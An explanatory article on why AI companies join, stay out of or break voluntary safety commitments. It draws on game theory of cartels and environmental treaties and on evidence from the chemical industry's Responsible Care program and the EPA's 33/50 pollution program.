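# Holdouts and free riders in voluntary AI safety commitments

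## Why companies join, stay out or break a shared promise

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies to take precautions that no law requires, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Since 2023, many of the best-known developers have signed at least one such promise, usually at a government's prompting, while others have declined. Older industries have been making similar promises for longer. US chemical makers, for instance, started a program called Responsible Care in 1989. Economists who study these promises borrow most of their theory from work on price cartels and environmental treaties, which involve the same problem. A company that holds back makes a sacrifice, while much of the benefit goes to everyone.

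A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise about conduct that a company may decline to make and that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. For example, a developer might promise to let outside experts test each new model before release by attacking it. A company that formally agrees is a *signatory*, whether or not it keeps its word. A *holdout* is a company that the promise is meant to cover but that does not sign, for whatever reason, such as a developer whose models are as capable as the signatories' models. A *free rider* benefits from other companies' restraint without bearing its share of the burden. A developer that never signs or tests but still enjoys the public trust earned by its rivals' testing is both a holdout and a free rider, while one that signs and then skips the tests is only a free rider.

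How much a promise achieves depends on three quantities that cannot be read from a list of signatories. *Coverage* is the share of the risky activity that the promise applies to. Three signatories out of thirty AI companies can mean high coverage if those three train nearly all of the most capable models. The *additional effect* is the difference between what a signatory does and what it would have done without signing. It is zero for a developer that already ran every test it promised to run. *Leakage* is the movement of risky activity or customers from companies that accept a restriction to companies that do not. For example, a user refused by one chatbot may take the same request to a holdout's chatbot.

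Companies also choose whether to join, so members and non-members differ before the program starts, which is called *self-selection*. If the developers with the largest safety teams are the ones that sign, anyone comparing signatories with holdouts will mistake an existing gap for an effect of the promise. In *adverse selection*, worse performers are more likely to join because they gain more from the program's good reputation. For example, a developer that has just had an embarrassing safety failure may be the most eager to sign.

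### What a signature buys

Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, counted only about seven US trade associations with codes of environmental practice, out of thousands of national associations. Most of the seven represented industries that the public distrusted, such as chemicals, oil and forestry. Drug makers, whose products people credit for their recoveries, saw no need for a code. Nash also points to the structure of chemicals, oil and forestry, where a few very large companies dominate. Each accounts for so much of its industry's reputation that it has reason to pay to repair it. Textile makers instead wanted to stand out to clothing brands that had their own conduct codes. Because their association made its code optional, only about a third of its members adopted it.

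The shared reputation matters because outsiders often cannot tell a careful company from a careless one. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) builds its account on this point. If customers, campaigners and regulators could see each company's performance, they would reward the careful and punish the careless, so each company would have its own reason to behave well and no joint promise would be necessary. When they cannot see it, one company's accident brings suspicion and regulation on the whole industry, and the benefits of a company's good conduct are shared with its competitors.

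Signing can also benefit the company itself, by reassuring customers and serving as evidence in a lawsuit that it took reasonable care. These benefits are greatest for companies with something to hide, so adverse selection follows unless someone screens applicants. Lenox sorts companies by whether they join and whether they restrain themselves. Leaders do both, laggards join but change nothing, loners restrain themselves without joining, and free riders do neither. Under the broader definition of free riding, laggards are free riders too. Unlike companies that openly refuse to join, they also make membership less informative about the leaders.

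### Staying out for other reasons

A missing signature is weak evidence of free riding, as Lenox's loners show. A company may stay out because its lawyers fear that plaintiffs could later use a clause as an admission, or that the clause conflicts with a law at home. Antitrust law also makes companies nervous about any agreement among competitors. Other companies may belong to a rival scheme, and a developer that follows a comparable national code and runs comparable tests is already doing its share of the work.

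Some companies are never invited to join, and their exclusion may be deliberate. Brau and Carraro (2009), in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets*, find that signatories can have an incentive to cap the number of members, and advise regulators against closed membership for that reason. A company that is invited may refuse at first in order to join later on better terms. The more the other companies need its signature, the more it can ask for.

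The right remedy depends on why a company stays out. Redrafting a clause wins over a company that objects to it on legal grounds, but not a free rider, which stays out because it gains more that way. The useful evidence is therefore whether a holdout takes the promised precaution anyway. If it does, its refusal to sign has not reduced safety.

### Ten labs and one precaution

The standard account of free riding began with price-fixing. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) considered an industry of identical firms in which some form a cartel, cut their output and so raise the price. The firms outside the cartel always earn more than the members, because they sell at the same high price without cutting their own output. The economist George Stigler had already observed, in a line they quote, that a firm trying to arrange a merger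 will get from its rivals "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation."

D'Aspremont and colleagues showed that when the number of firms is finite, at least one stable cartel always exists, because a firm that leaves also changes the price. A cartel is stable if no member would earn more by leaving, once the effect of its own departure is counted (internal stability), and no outsider would earn more by joining (external stability). Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked the same question about treaties, which no third party can enforce. Safety pledges also have this structure, with the large difference that they are supposed to help the public, whereas a cartel's restraint harms it.

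Suppose ten identical AI labs can each adopt one precaution, such as a month of safety testing before every release. Adopting it costs a lab 3.5 units of profit and gives each of the ten labs, including the adopter, a benefit of 1 unit, because a serious accident anywhere would hurt them all. The arithmetic is the same as in a simple emissions game for countries in Okada (2022), *Global Climate Cooperation without Sanctions*.

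Adopting the precaution costs a lab 3.5 and returns 1 to it, so a lab that adopts is 2.5 worse off than if it had not, whatever the other nine do. Without an agreement, then, no lab adopts the precaution, and each earns 0. If all ten adopted it, each would receive 10 in benefits and pay 3.5, for a net gain of 6.5.

Now suppose each lab can choose whether to sign a pledge, and the signatories then do whatever is best for them as a group. Three signatories would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 by acting, so they do nothing. Four would each get 0.5, so they act. When at least four labs sign, a pledge of *k* labs gives each member *k* − 3.5 and each outsider *k*.

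| Labs that act | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | A member that left would earn | All ten labs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 | 32.5 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 6 | 45.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 8 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | (none) | 9 | 65 |

Four is the only group size above zero at which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. If one of the four members left, the other three would give up, and the leaver's income would fall from 0.5 to zero. A fifth lab would earn 1.5 by joining, compared with the 4 it already earns outside. In any larger group, a member gains 2.5 by leaving, which is the cost it saves minus the one unit of benefit it loses. The pledge therefore covers 40 percent of the labs and produces 26 of the 65 units that full cooperation would have produced. The six labs that did nothing collect 24 of those 26 units.

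Okada gives the general rule that the size of the stable group is the smallest whole number greater than the cost divided by the benefit. With a cost of 3.5 and a benefit of 1, that number is four. If engineers cut the cost of the precaution to 1.5, two labs are enough to make it worthwhile, so the pledge shrinks from four members to two, even though the case for universal adoption has become stronger. All ten labs sign only if the cost is between 9 and 10, when each gains little from cooperating (0.5 at a cost of 9.5).

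Researchers dispute how far to trust that last result. Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, derive the same rule from the same linear game, but show that another common choice of payoffs breaks the link between large gains and small groups. They consider the general claim unwarranted. There is broader support for the finding that cooperation is harder with many participants. Barrett found, in two different models, that self-enforcing agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. In one worked example by d'Aspremont and colleagues, the stable cartel has three members however large the industry grows. In an industry of infinitely many tiny firms, no cartel is stable, because no single departure moves the price. AI is a fairly hopeful case in this respect, because there are few frontier developers (companies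 whose models are at or near the highest capability available at the time) and each is big enough for its exit to matter.

The game does not determine which of the 210 possible groups of four labs will sign. Every lab would rather be among the six that stay out, so each has reason to wait and see whether four others sign.

### Clauses, rewards and the least careful lab

Treaties often contain a *minimum participation clause*, under which the agreement binds its signatories only once a stated number or share of parties has joined. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, note that such clauses are especially frequent in treaties on global commons, where the temptation to free ride is strong. If the ten-lab pledge had such a clause with the minimum set at ten, every signature would be decisive. A lab would get 6.5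 by signing and 0 by refusing, because its refusal would bring down the whole pledge, so in theory all ten would sign.

If one lab refuses anyway, the remaining nine can honor the clause and earn nothing, or ignore it and earn 5.5 each. They will be strongly tempted to ignore it, and the tenth lab, foreseeing this, refuses and earns 9. The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, judged that the threat to do nothing will lack credibility in the vast majority of cases. In the ten-lab game, the threat is credible when the clause requires four signatures, because the other three labs would be better off giving up if one refused. But four labs sign even without a clause. Requiring unanimity also gives every lab a veto it can bargain with. The other nine gain a total of 58.5 from the last signature, and the last lab to sign can ask for a good part of it.

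A minimum-membership clause is more likely to work when someone other than the signatories controls it. In Brau and Carraro's model, a regulator proposes the agreement and sets the threshold, and firms face a binding policy such as a carbon tax if they make no joint effort. No firm signs if outsiders share fully in the benefits, but every firm signs if signatories keep some of the benefits to themselves and the regulator requires a minimum number of members. These results differ from those of the ten-lab game, where four labs sign, because that game assumes that if one of the four quit, the other three would too. Brau and Carraro treat this as an extra assumption that needs its own defense, and without it even the four-lab pledge disappears.

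The more dependable remedy is to change the payoffs of joining and staying out. A *member-only benefit* is an advantage, such as insurance, government contracts or lighter supervision, that only members in good standing receive. A lab gains 9 − 6.5 = 2.5 by leaving the full pledge, so a benefit worth 2.5 to each member, or a penalty of 2.5 on each outsider, removes the temptation to leave. (At exactly 2.5 a lab is indifferent, and by the usual convention it signs.) Somebody has to provide the benefits, which total 25. If a penalty works, nobody bears it, because no lab stays outside.

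A modest reward for members can reduce the number of labs that join. If the member-only benefit is worth 1, the net cost of the precaution falls to 2.5, and three labs are enough to make acting worthwhile. By Okada's rule, the stable group then shrinks from four labs to three, because the smaller group can more easily manage without the rest.

Signatories can seldom impose the penalty themselves. Lenox points out that US antitrust law forbids companies to boycott a competitor collectively or to raise its costs, so the harshest sanction a voluntary program can use is expulsion, which doesn't threaten a company that never joined. Governments have more options, and Lenox mentions preference in procurement, easier permit reviews and lower fines as possible rewards. Among countries, the penalty is trade sanctions, but Okada notes that punishing is costly for the punisher too, and each country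 would like the others to do it.

The discussion so far has assumed that a ninth careful lab adds as much safety as the first, but this isn't true for every danger. *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) studies cases in which the smallest contribution sets the benefit for everybody. The classic example is a ring of dykes around low-lying land, where water comes in at the lowest stretch. The paper's other examples include epidemics and money laundering. An AI counterpart would be a model that can walk an amateur through making a pathogen. Nine labs that train their models to refuse protect hardly anyone if a tenth lab's equally capable model answers.

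Suppose that in the ten-lab game every lab receives a benefit of 10 if all ten take the precaution, and nothing if even one does not. A single holdout now wipes out the whole benefit, and the nine careful labs lose 3.5 each. But the holdout can no longer free ride. If the other nine take the precaution, it gets 6.5 by joining and 0 by refusing, so it does better by joining, provided it trusts them. If each lab expects the others to cut corners, though, it does better by cutting corners too, so both outcomes are equally self-sustaining.

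Caparrós and Finus find that an agreement adds little when players are identical, because they all want the same outcome and need only settle on it. Cooperation is harder when players differ. Suppose a precaution is worth 10 to each of ten labs, but only if all of them take it. It costs nine labs 3.5 each and the tenth 12, perhaps because the tenth lab's whole business depends on releasing models quickly. The tenth lab would lose 2 by joining, so it refuses, and no lab gets the benefit. The other nine could cover that loss for about 0.22 each and still keep nearly all of their gain of 6.5 each. Caparrós and Finus show that with well-designed transfers like this, even an agreement among all players can be stable. When the least careful company sets the risk, paying the holdout may be the cheapest safety measure, though it looks unfair. It also gives every lab a reason to exaggerate its costs.

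### Signing to head off a law

Companies often sign because they expect something worse if they don't. Suppose a bill would cost a company 10 and has a 30 percent chance of passing. The expected cost is 3, so the company gains from any voluntary deal that costs less than 3 and prevents the bill. If the chance of passage rises to 80 percent, the company will accept a deal that costs up to 8. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) built the standard model on this reasoning. In the model, when there is a single firm, there is always some deal that both the firm and the regulator prefer to waiting for the legislature. How much the firm concedes depends on how likely the law is. A sufficiently credible threat can raise the deal to the socially ideal level of restraint, but doesn't necessarily do so.

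A voluntary deal is therefore stronger when the threat of legislation behind it is more credible, and companies should promise more while legislators are drafting a bill than after the bill has died. A company that signed to avoid a law also has less reason to comply once the law is no longer in prospect. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) treats both the threatened rule and its chance of adoption as outcomes of the model, rather than fixing them in advance. In practice, the companies under threat can influence both by lobbying and by citing the pledge itself as proof that legislation is unnecessary.

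Free riding returns when there are several companies, because a law that never passes spares everyone. Segerson and Miceli conclude that this can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, are more encouraging, and their smallest example shows why. Two identical firms each emit 10 units of pollution and earn 100. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 to 16 and threatens a tax of 4 per unit if the firms do not do so voluntarily. Under the tax, each firm would cut to 8 units and keep 64 after paying. If both volunteer, each cuts to 8, pays no tax and keeps 96. If only one volunteers, it has to cut to 6 and keeps 84, while the other still emits 10 and keeps 100.

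One firm volunteers and the other does not. The volunteer would rather be the other firm, but if it quit, it would face the tax and its payoff would fall from 84 to 64. With many firms, the smallest group that can profitably meet the target by itself does so, and the rest do nothing.

This free riding does different damage than in the ten-lab game. The public still gets the full promised reduction because the regulator fixed the target in advance, but the two firms earn less together when one does all the work. Before any tax, they earn 184 that way and 192 when they share the work. A tougher target brings back the risk of failure. If the regulator asks for 12 units instead of 16, a lone volunteer keeps 36, the same as under the tax, so it also becomes a stable outcome for neither firm to act.

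Dawson and Segerson's result depends on a measurable target and a tax that applies automatically if the industry misses it. A regulator can count tons of emissions, but an AI pledge to "manage severe risks" specifies no quantity. If nobody can tell when the signatories have failed, the tax can't take effect automatically.

A government can also apply the threat only to outsiders, which makes exemption from it a member-only benefit. Brau and Carraro cite Denmark, which lowered the carbon tax bills of energy-intensive firms that signed agreements to invest in efficiency, and Britain, which cut its climate change levy by 80 percent for companies in its climate agreements. In the ten-lab game, an exemption worth at least 2.5 to each signatory would lead all ten labs to join. A threat that applies equally to signatories and holdouts doesn't change how much better or worse off a lab is inside the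 agreement than outside it.

### Where AI developers differ from the ten labs

Real developers differ in size, in how they make money and in how much an industry-wide loss of trust would hurt them. A developer prominent enough to gain 4 units of benefit from its own precaution, instead of 1, will bear the 3.5-unit cost with or without a pledge. It makes an excellent founding signatory, but signing doesn't change its behavior. A developer with unusually high costs may lose by joining even when the group as a whole gains, and Okada observes that such parties need compensation before they will sign. AI companies have no established way of paying one another to be careful, and antitrust authorities might well object if they tried.

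The example also assumes that the ten labs never lose business to other companies. In the cartel that d'Aspremont and colleagues describe, outsiders respond to the members' restraint by producing more, and AI developers outside a pledge can do the same. Suppose that each time a lab takes the precaution, enough customers move to outside companies to undo a quarter of the benefit. The benefit per lab falls from 1 to 0.75, and it now takes five labs to make acting worthwhile, with each of the five gaining 0.25. If the loss of customers undoes 65 percent of the benefit, all ten labs acting together only break even.

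Commitments are even harder to sustain when members cannot see what the others do. The ten-lab game assumes that signatories keep their commitments, and Okada, like most of the treaty literature, assumes that some outside mechanism enforces the group's decision. An inspector can measure the traces of a month of factory emissions, but may have only the developer's word for a month of internal safety testing. If one member of the group of four secretly skips the precaution, the other three carry on because they do not know. The cheat earns 3 instead of 0.5, and each honest member loses 0.5. Every member faces the same temptation, and the fear of collapse that held the group together no longer restrains anyone, because the group collapses only after a breach that the others can see.

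Rewards for membership make free riding worse if a company only has to sign to receive them. A lab that signs a ten-lab pledge, skips the precaution and collects a member-only benefit of 2.5 earns 11.5, more than it could by keeping the pledge or refusing to sign. Lenox therefore ranks monitoring and expulsion above any other way a program might deal with members that lag behind.

Developers choose again with every model whether to keep a shared promise. They can rewrite their policies between models, and some have tied their own precautions to what rivals do. In principle, repeated choices help sustain cooperation, because labs can respond to a defection by withdrawing their own cooperation later. But a threat to punish forever is hard to believe when forgiving would leave everyone better off, and Barrett found that agreements relying only on credible threats achieve little when there are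 many participants. Okada shows all countries joining under the assumption that no member can ever leave, which a voluntary commitment cannot guarantee.

Karp and Sakamoto let members leave at any time, with no sanctions or side payments, and still find that a large agreement can last if the parties hold the right beliefs about what would happen next. The same reasoning applies to the ten labs. Suppose each round of talks produces either a full pledge of ten or the usual pledge of four, with the four labs chosen at random, and suppose a lab values income in the next round at nine-tenths of the same income now. The pledge of four never lasts, because members earning 0.5 would rather reopen the talks. The pledge of ten lasts only if a lab that stays out cannot count on free riding on the other nine indefinitely, so the nine must be willing to abandon their own pledge, worth 5.5 to each of them,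 in the hope of getting all ten next time.

With these numbers, the full pledge holds when each round of talks has between roughly a 23 and a 56 percent chance of producing it. If the labs think the chance is lower, nine of them settle for a pledge without the tenth, which rides free. If they think it is higher, a lab can sit out one round, collect its 9 and expect a new pledge of all ten almost immediately.

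## The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

Responsible Care allows an unusually direct test of these theories. American law requires larger chemical plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners have promised to reduce them, so researchers can compare the emissions of members and non-members over many years.

Responsible Care grew out of the disaster in Bhopal, India, where methyl isocyanate gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant on December 3, 1984, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Only one company was responsible, but *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) describes how quickly the accident hurt other chemical companies. Insurers became reluctant to cover any chemical operations, even those that posed no danger to the public. A vice president of Dow Chemical recalled learning that his company could have the best record in the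 world, but "if another company had an accident, all of us would ..."

Favorable opinion of chemical companies in polls fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990, and unfavorable opinion rose from 40 to 58 percent, according to King and Lenox (2000) in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

Other industries share reputations in this way. Barnett and King cite research from 1985 showing that a drug recall by one company took 1 percent off the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. Governments can also charge a whole industry for damage done by some of its members. US officials could not tell which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so they charged every chemical producer a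 fee to clean them up. Losses like these give a careful company a reason to spend money on improving its competitors' conduct.

### What members promised

The Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), the industry's trade association, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output. Only members received the association's lobbying and other services, so a company that wanted them had to accept the program.

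The program had ten guiding principles and six codes. The codes covered emergency planning in nearby communities, pollution, the safety of chemical processes, workers' health, distribution, and the handling of products after sale. They listed more than 100 management practices but set no performance levels. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy this code by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

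Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. No outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist."

Some scholars expected gentle pressure to be enough to make companies improve. The association held thousands of meetings a year, where leading companies could find lagging ones and offer help. They thought executives would be embarrassed if their companies compared badly with their peers, and engineers could exchange methods that saved money and reduced pollution. Many economists predicted instead that companies would join to improve their reputations without doing the work. King and Lenox tested both predictions.

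### Which companies belonged

King and Lenox assembled records for about 1,500 companies and 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions of each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, which they measured by the size of spill that the government treats as an emergency. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what a plant of a given size, making a given type of product, would normally emit in that year. A plant's score was the gap between this estimate and its actual emissions, and a company's score was the average across its plants.

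In 1990, the program's 130 members in this sample made up less than 9 percent of the companies but owned about a third of the plants. Members tended to be large, to specialize in chemicals and to have names that business students recognized. Such companies have the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation, so their membership fits the shared-reputation account.

Members also worked in more polluting branches of the industry, and they emitted more than comparable plants within the same branch. King and Lenox interpret this as adverse selection, because heavy polluters are more likely to face lawsuits and campaigns and so have more use for the cover of membership. They also offer more innocent explanations: members may have reported their emissions more carefully, or they may have needed fewer workers for the same output, which would make a plant look dirty for its size.

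The timing also weakens the case for adverse selection. The association imposed the program on its existing members, so the 1990 membership largely reflects who had joined a lobbying group before the codes existed. Dirty companies could have left, but their staying doesn't show that the codes attracted them. The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 provide a better test because they knew about the codes when they joined. They too were dirtier than comparable non-members, though the statistical evidence is weaker than for the 1990 membership. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving.

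Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade-association programs, because a single program cannot show whether the threat of expulsion changes who joins. The sample covered over 4,000 US companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. By Lenox's account, heavier polluters were more likely to join at least one of the programs, while cleaner companies were more likely to join another. The programs that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling noncompliant members, and the less successful ones did not. The threat of expulsion is a plausible explanation, because a polluter gains little from a membership it expects to lose. But Lenox presents this explanation as speculation, and programs in different industries differ in many other ways that could affect who joins.

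### Pollution after joining

King and Lenox found no evidence that joining Responsible Care made companies improve. If it had, the members' high emissions would not count against the program. From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members of similar size, product mix and initial emissions. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, which removes any permanent differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That comparison has little power to detect an effect, because it relies on the companies that joined or left during those years. King and Lenox are cautious about concluding that membership slowed improvement, but more confident that it did not speed it up.

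The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and they fell faster after 1990 than before. In the simpler of King and Lenox's two company-level estimates, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the program began, while members' rate rose by less than 2. Their plant-level estimates show a larger increase for members, but still a smaller one than for non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, non-members did extra work because of a promise they had not made, which is the opposite of free riding.

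In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger object that King and Lenox did not deal adequately with self-selection, which could bias the comparison in either direction. The program would look worse than it is if companies that struggle to reduce pollution join to get help or deflect criticism, and better than it is if companies that were about to reduce pollution anyway join to get credit for it.

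To solve this, the researchers looked for something that affects a company's decision to join but has no direct effect on pollution at the plant under study, which economists call an instrumental variable. Suppose local regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow will then have to do some of the work that Responsible Care requires anyway, so joining would take less extra work. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, even though nobody there pressed for a cleanup. The researchers can then use pollution at plants like the one in Louisiana to estimate the effect of membership separately from the reasons for joining. For companies with a single plant, they used other influences on the decision, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before the program existed.

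The version of the study published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. On average, members' plants emitted 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically comparable plants outside the program. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4 percent a year, so membership offset nearly four years of that decline.

The finding that membership brought no benefit is more secure than the exact figure. The Dow example works only if a cleaner process developed in New Jersey does not spread to Louisiana, and statistical checks can fail to contradict that assumption without proving it. An earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, found smaller increases that were mostly indistinguishable from zero. But neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average. Membership may even have increased pollution, which is possible if it shields a company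 from lawsuits and campaigners and so gives it less reason to clean up.

### Accidents

The same two researchers found much more favorable results for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) followed 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, again using an instrumental variable to deal with self-selection. It estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. For accidents involving chemical processes or breaches of the program's codes, the reduction was 85.9 percent.

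They also tried a simpler method, matching each member's plant with a similar non-member's plant. This gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants each year, less than a quarter of the earlier estimate. Matching cannot correct for differences the data do not record, such as how seriously managers already took safety. The instrumental variable measures the pressure on a company to reduce pollution, and the researchers assume this pressure does not affect accidents directly. But a company that replaces old equipment to reduce its emissions might also have fewer explosions, and that reduction would be wrongly counted as an effect of the program.

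Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year. Accidents in the US chemical industry cost a total of $3 billion to $5 billion a year, according to slides for the study *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* A real reduction in accidents would be the strongest evidence that the program changed members' behavior.

Members may have worked harder on accidents than on pollution because accidents cost them more. Barnett and King found that a chemical company lost about 1.4 percent of its stock-market value in the five days after an average accident at one of its plants, and a further 2.6 percent if a worker died. Explosions also make the news, which routine emissions seldom do. King and Lenox had noted that the chemical companies were protecting their reputation, unlike fishermen who agree to limit their catch to protect the fish. A program meant to protect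 its members' reputation will do most about the harms that outsiders notice.

### Who gained from the program

Barnett and King also measured how much one company's accident harmed the others. They studied 735 companies with chemical operations and 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, excluding Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they calculated how far the other companies' share prices departed over five days from what the whole market's movement would predict.

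Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same branch of the industry about 0.3 percent of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1 percent. After the program began, it was negligible. Barnett and King tested whether fading memories of Bhopal explained the recovery, but the time elapsed since the disaster added no significant explanatory power. Accidents account for only a tiny part of the movement in share prices, so these are estimates of small average effects in very noisy data.

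The improvement came about because accidents at members' plants did less harm to the rest of the industry than before. But members were no better protected than non-members when another company had an accident. In the terms of the ten-lab game, the members produced a benefit that everyone received.

Barnett and King think the program worked through communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, explained their risks to local officials and helped one another respond quickly when something went wrong, while the association spent millions on advertising. One city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears. Barnett and King did not measure this outreach directly, but it would explain how the program could calm investors without reducing pollution. Such reassurance is valuable to the industry whether or not the public is any safer, but if the accident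 estimates are right, it was partly justified.

*The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (Lenox, 2006) uses ten years of data on the chemical industry to examine why members stayed in Responsible Care despite free riding. The evidence suggests that they wanted to sustain a program that was good for the whole industry, rather than to collect a benefit available only to members.

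This motive makes sense for a company whose departure would matter. In his earlier work, Lenox names Dow and DuPont as such leaders and thinks the program would probably have collapsed without them. The companies that stayed out and did nothing tended to be small or to make few chemicals, and outsiders would hardly have noticed their absence. Dow and DuPont resemble the four labs in the ten-lab game, each of which stays because the others would give up if it left.

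The hundredth member is harder to explain this way, since the program could easily have survived without it. Barnett and King treat why companies join as an open question. They mention that large chemical companies, which buy much of what smaller ones make, may have pressed their suppliers to take part, but the evidence is a few anecdotes. The lobbying and legal cover may have been enough reason for some members to join.

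### The industry's reply and outside inspection

King says in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry at first resisted his and Lenox's findings. He says it then responded constructively by changing the program's leadership, introducing outside verification and designing a system for disciplining and helping companies that fell short. Barnett and King report that the association disciplined some members for lax behavior. King also describes later research in which members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced their generation of toxic chemicals.

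The American Chemistry Council says the program drives continual improvement and points to more than 20 years of published figures. Members report the number and severity of safety incidents at their plants, worker injuries and illnesses, transport accidents, hazardous air pollution and energy use, and they began reporting additional measures in 2024. The program is more open than it was in its early years, when companies sent their self-assessments only to the association.

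Figures for members alone cannot show how much difference Responsible Care made. Emissions were falling across the whole industry in the 1990s, so every member could have reported steady progress even if the program had achieved nothing. Injury rates have the same problem, because members are larger than most non-members and their safety might have improved anyway as they replaced old plants.

Even a comparison with non-members can mislead. Members' plants were dirtier on average, and King and Lenox found that dirty companies tend to improve faster whether or not they belong to the program. In the earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, toxicity-weighted air pollution per worker fell by 11.8 percent a year at members' plants between 1990 and 2000, and by only 2.6 percent a year at other plants. An association could present those numbers in good faith as proof of success, but the members'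 advantage disappeared when Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared members' plants with statistically equivalent ones.

The association made outside certification mandatory in 2005, which removed an obvious weakness in the program. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, tested whether the requirement made plants safer. They followed 1,136 plants owned by 566 companies from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in members' accidents after 2005 with the change among non-members, who faced no new requirement. This comparison should remove the effect of anything that affected the whole industry, such as a recession or a new federal rule.

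Certification had no statistically significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents, even after adjustment for self-selection. One possible reason is that auditors check whether a company meets the program's requirements, and the original codes specified procedures but set no targets for results. Another is that members may have already reduced their accidents in the 1990s, as Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate, leaving fewer for certification to prevent. However, serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement despite its large sample.

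## Government-sponsored pollution programs and who joined them

Governments also create voluntary programs and invite companies to join. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its first, the 33/50 Program, in February 1991. It asked manufacturers to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, to 33 percent below 1988 levels by 1992 and 50 percent below by 1995. The agency wanted to know whether asking companies to cut pollution voluntarily could reduce it faster than regulation alone.

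The percentages were national targets. Each company chose its own goal, deadline and method, and some promised reductions without giving a number. EPA declared the program "enforcement neutral" (quoted in Innes and Sam 2008), meaning that it would not give special scrutiny to companies that refused or relax normal enforcement for those that joined. Companies therefore gained very little from joining beyond technical advice and good publicity.

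In its final record of the program, EPA (1999) counted 10,167 eligible companies. It wrote to about 7,500 of them, and 1,294 joined. These were 13 percent of the eligible companies, but they had produced 62 percent of the 1988 releases. By 1995, total releases (including waste sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal) had fallen by 55 percent, and the country had reached the 50 percent target a year early.

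### When the reductions happened, and who made them

EPA's figures, in millions of pounds, separate the companies that joined from those that did not.

| | 1988 | 1990 | 1995 | Change 1988–1990 | Change 1990–1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that joined | 935 | 743 | 338 | −20.5% | −54.6% |
| Companies that did not | 562 | 522 | 335 | −7.1% | −35.8% |
| All companies | 1,496 | 1,265 | 672 | −15.4% | −46.9% |

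The total reduction was 824 million pounds. About 28 percent of it came before 1991, when EPA sent its first invitations. Companies that never joined also made about 28 percent of the reduction, some of it before 1991. Members cut 406 million pounds after 1990, or 49 percent of the total. That is the most the program could have achieved among its members, and it assumes they would have made none of those cuts without it.

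Congress's auditors made this point while the program was still running. In *Toxic Substances* (1994), GAO calculated that 40 percent of the reductions claimed by 1992 predated the program and that 26 percent came from non-participants. One Virginia company had released 646,000 pounds of the solvent dichloromethane in 1988 and none in 1990, because it had switched to a nontoxic substitute. This real improvement fell within the period EPA counted but came before the program existed. EPA replied that 1988 was the best base year available and that it wanted to recognize companies that had acted early.

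GAO also warned that nobody verified the figures. Companies estimated their own releases and could change their method from year to year. In one EPA-funded sample, 24 percent of plants had changed methods between 1989 and 1990.

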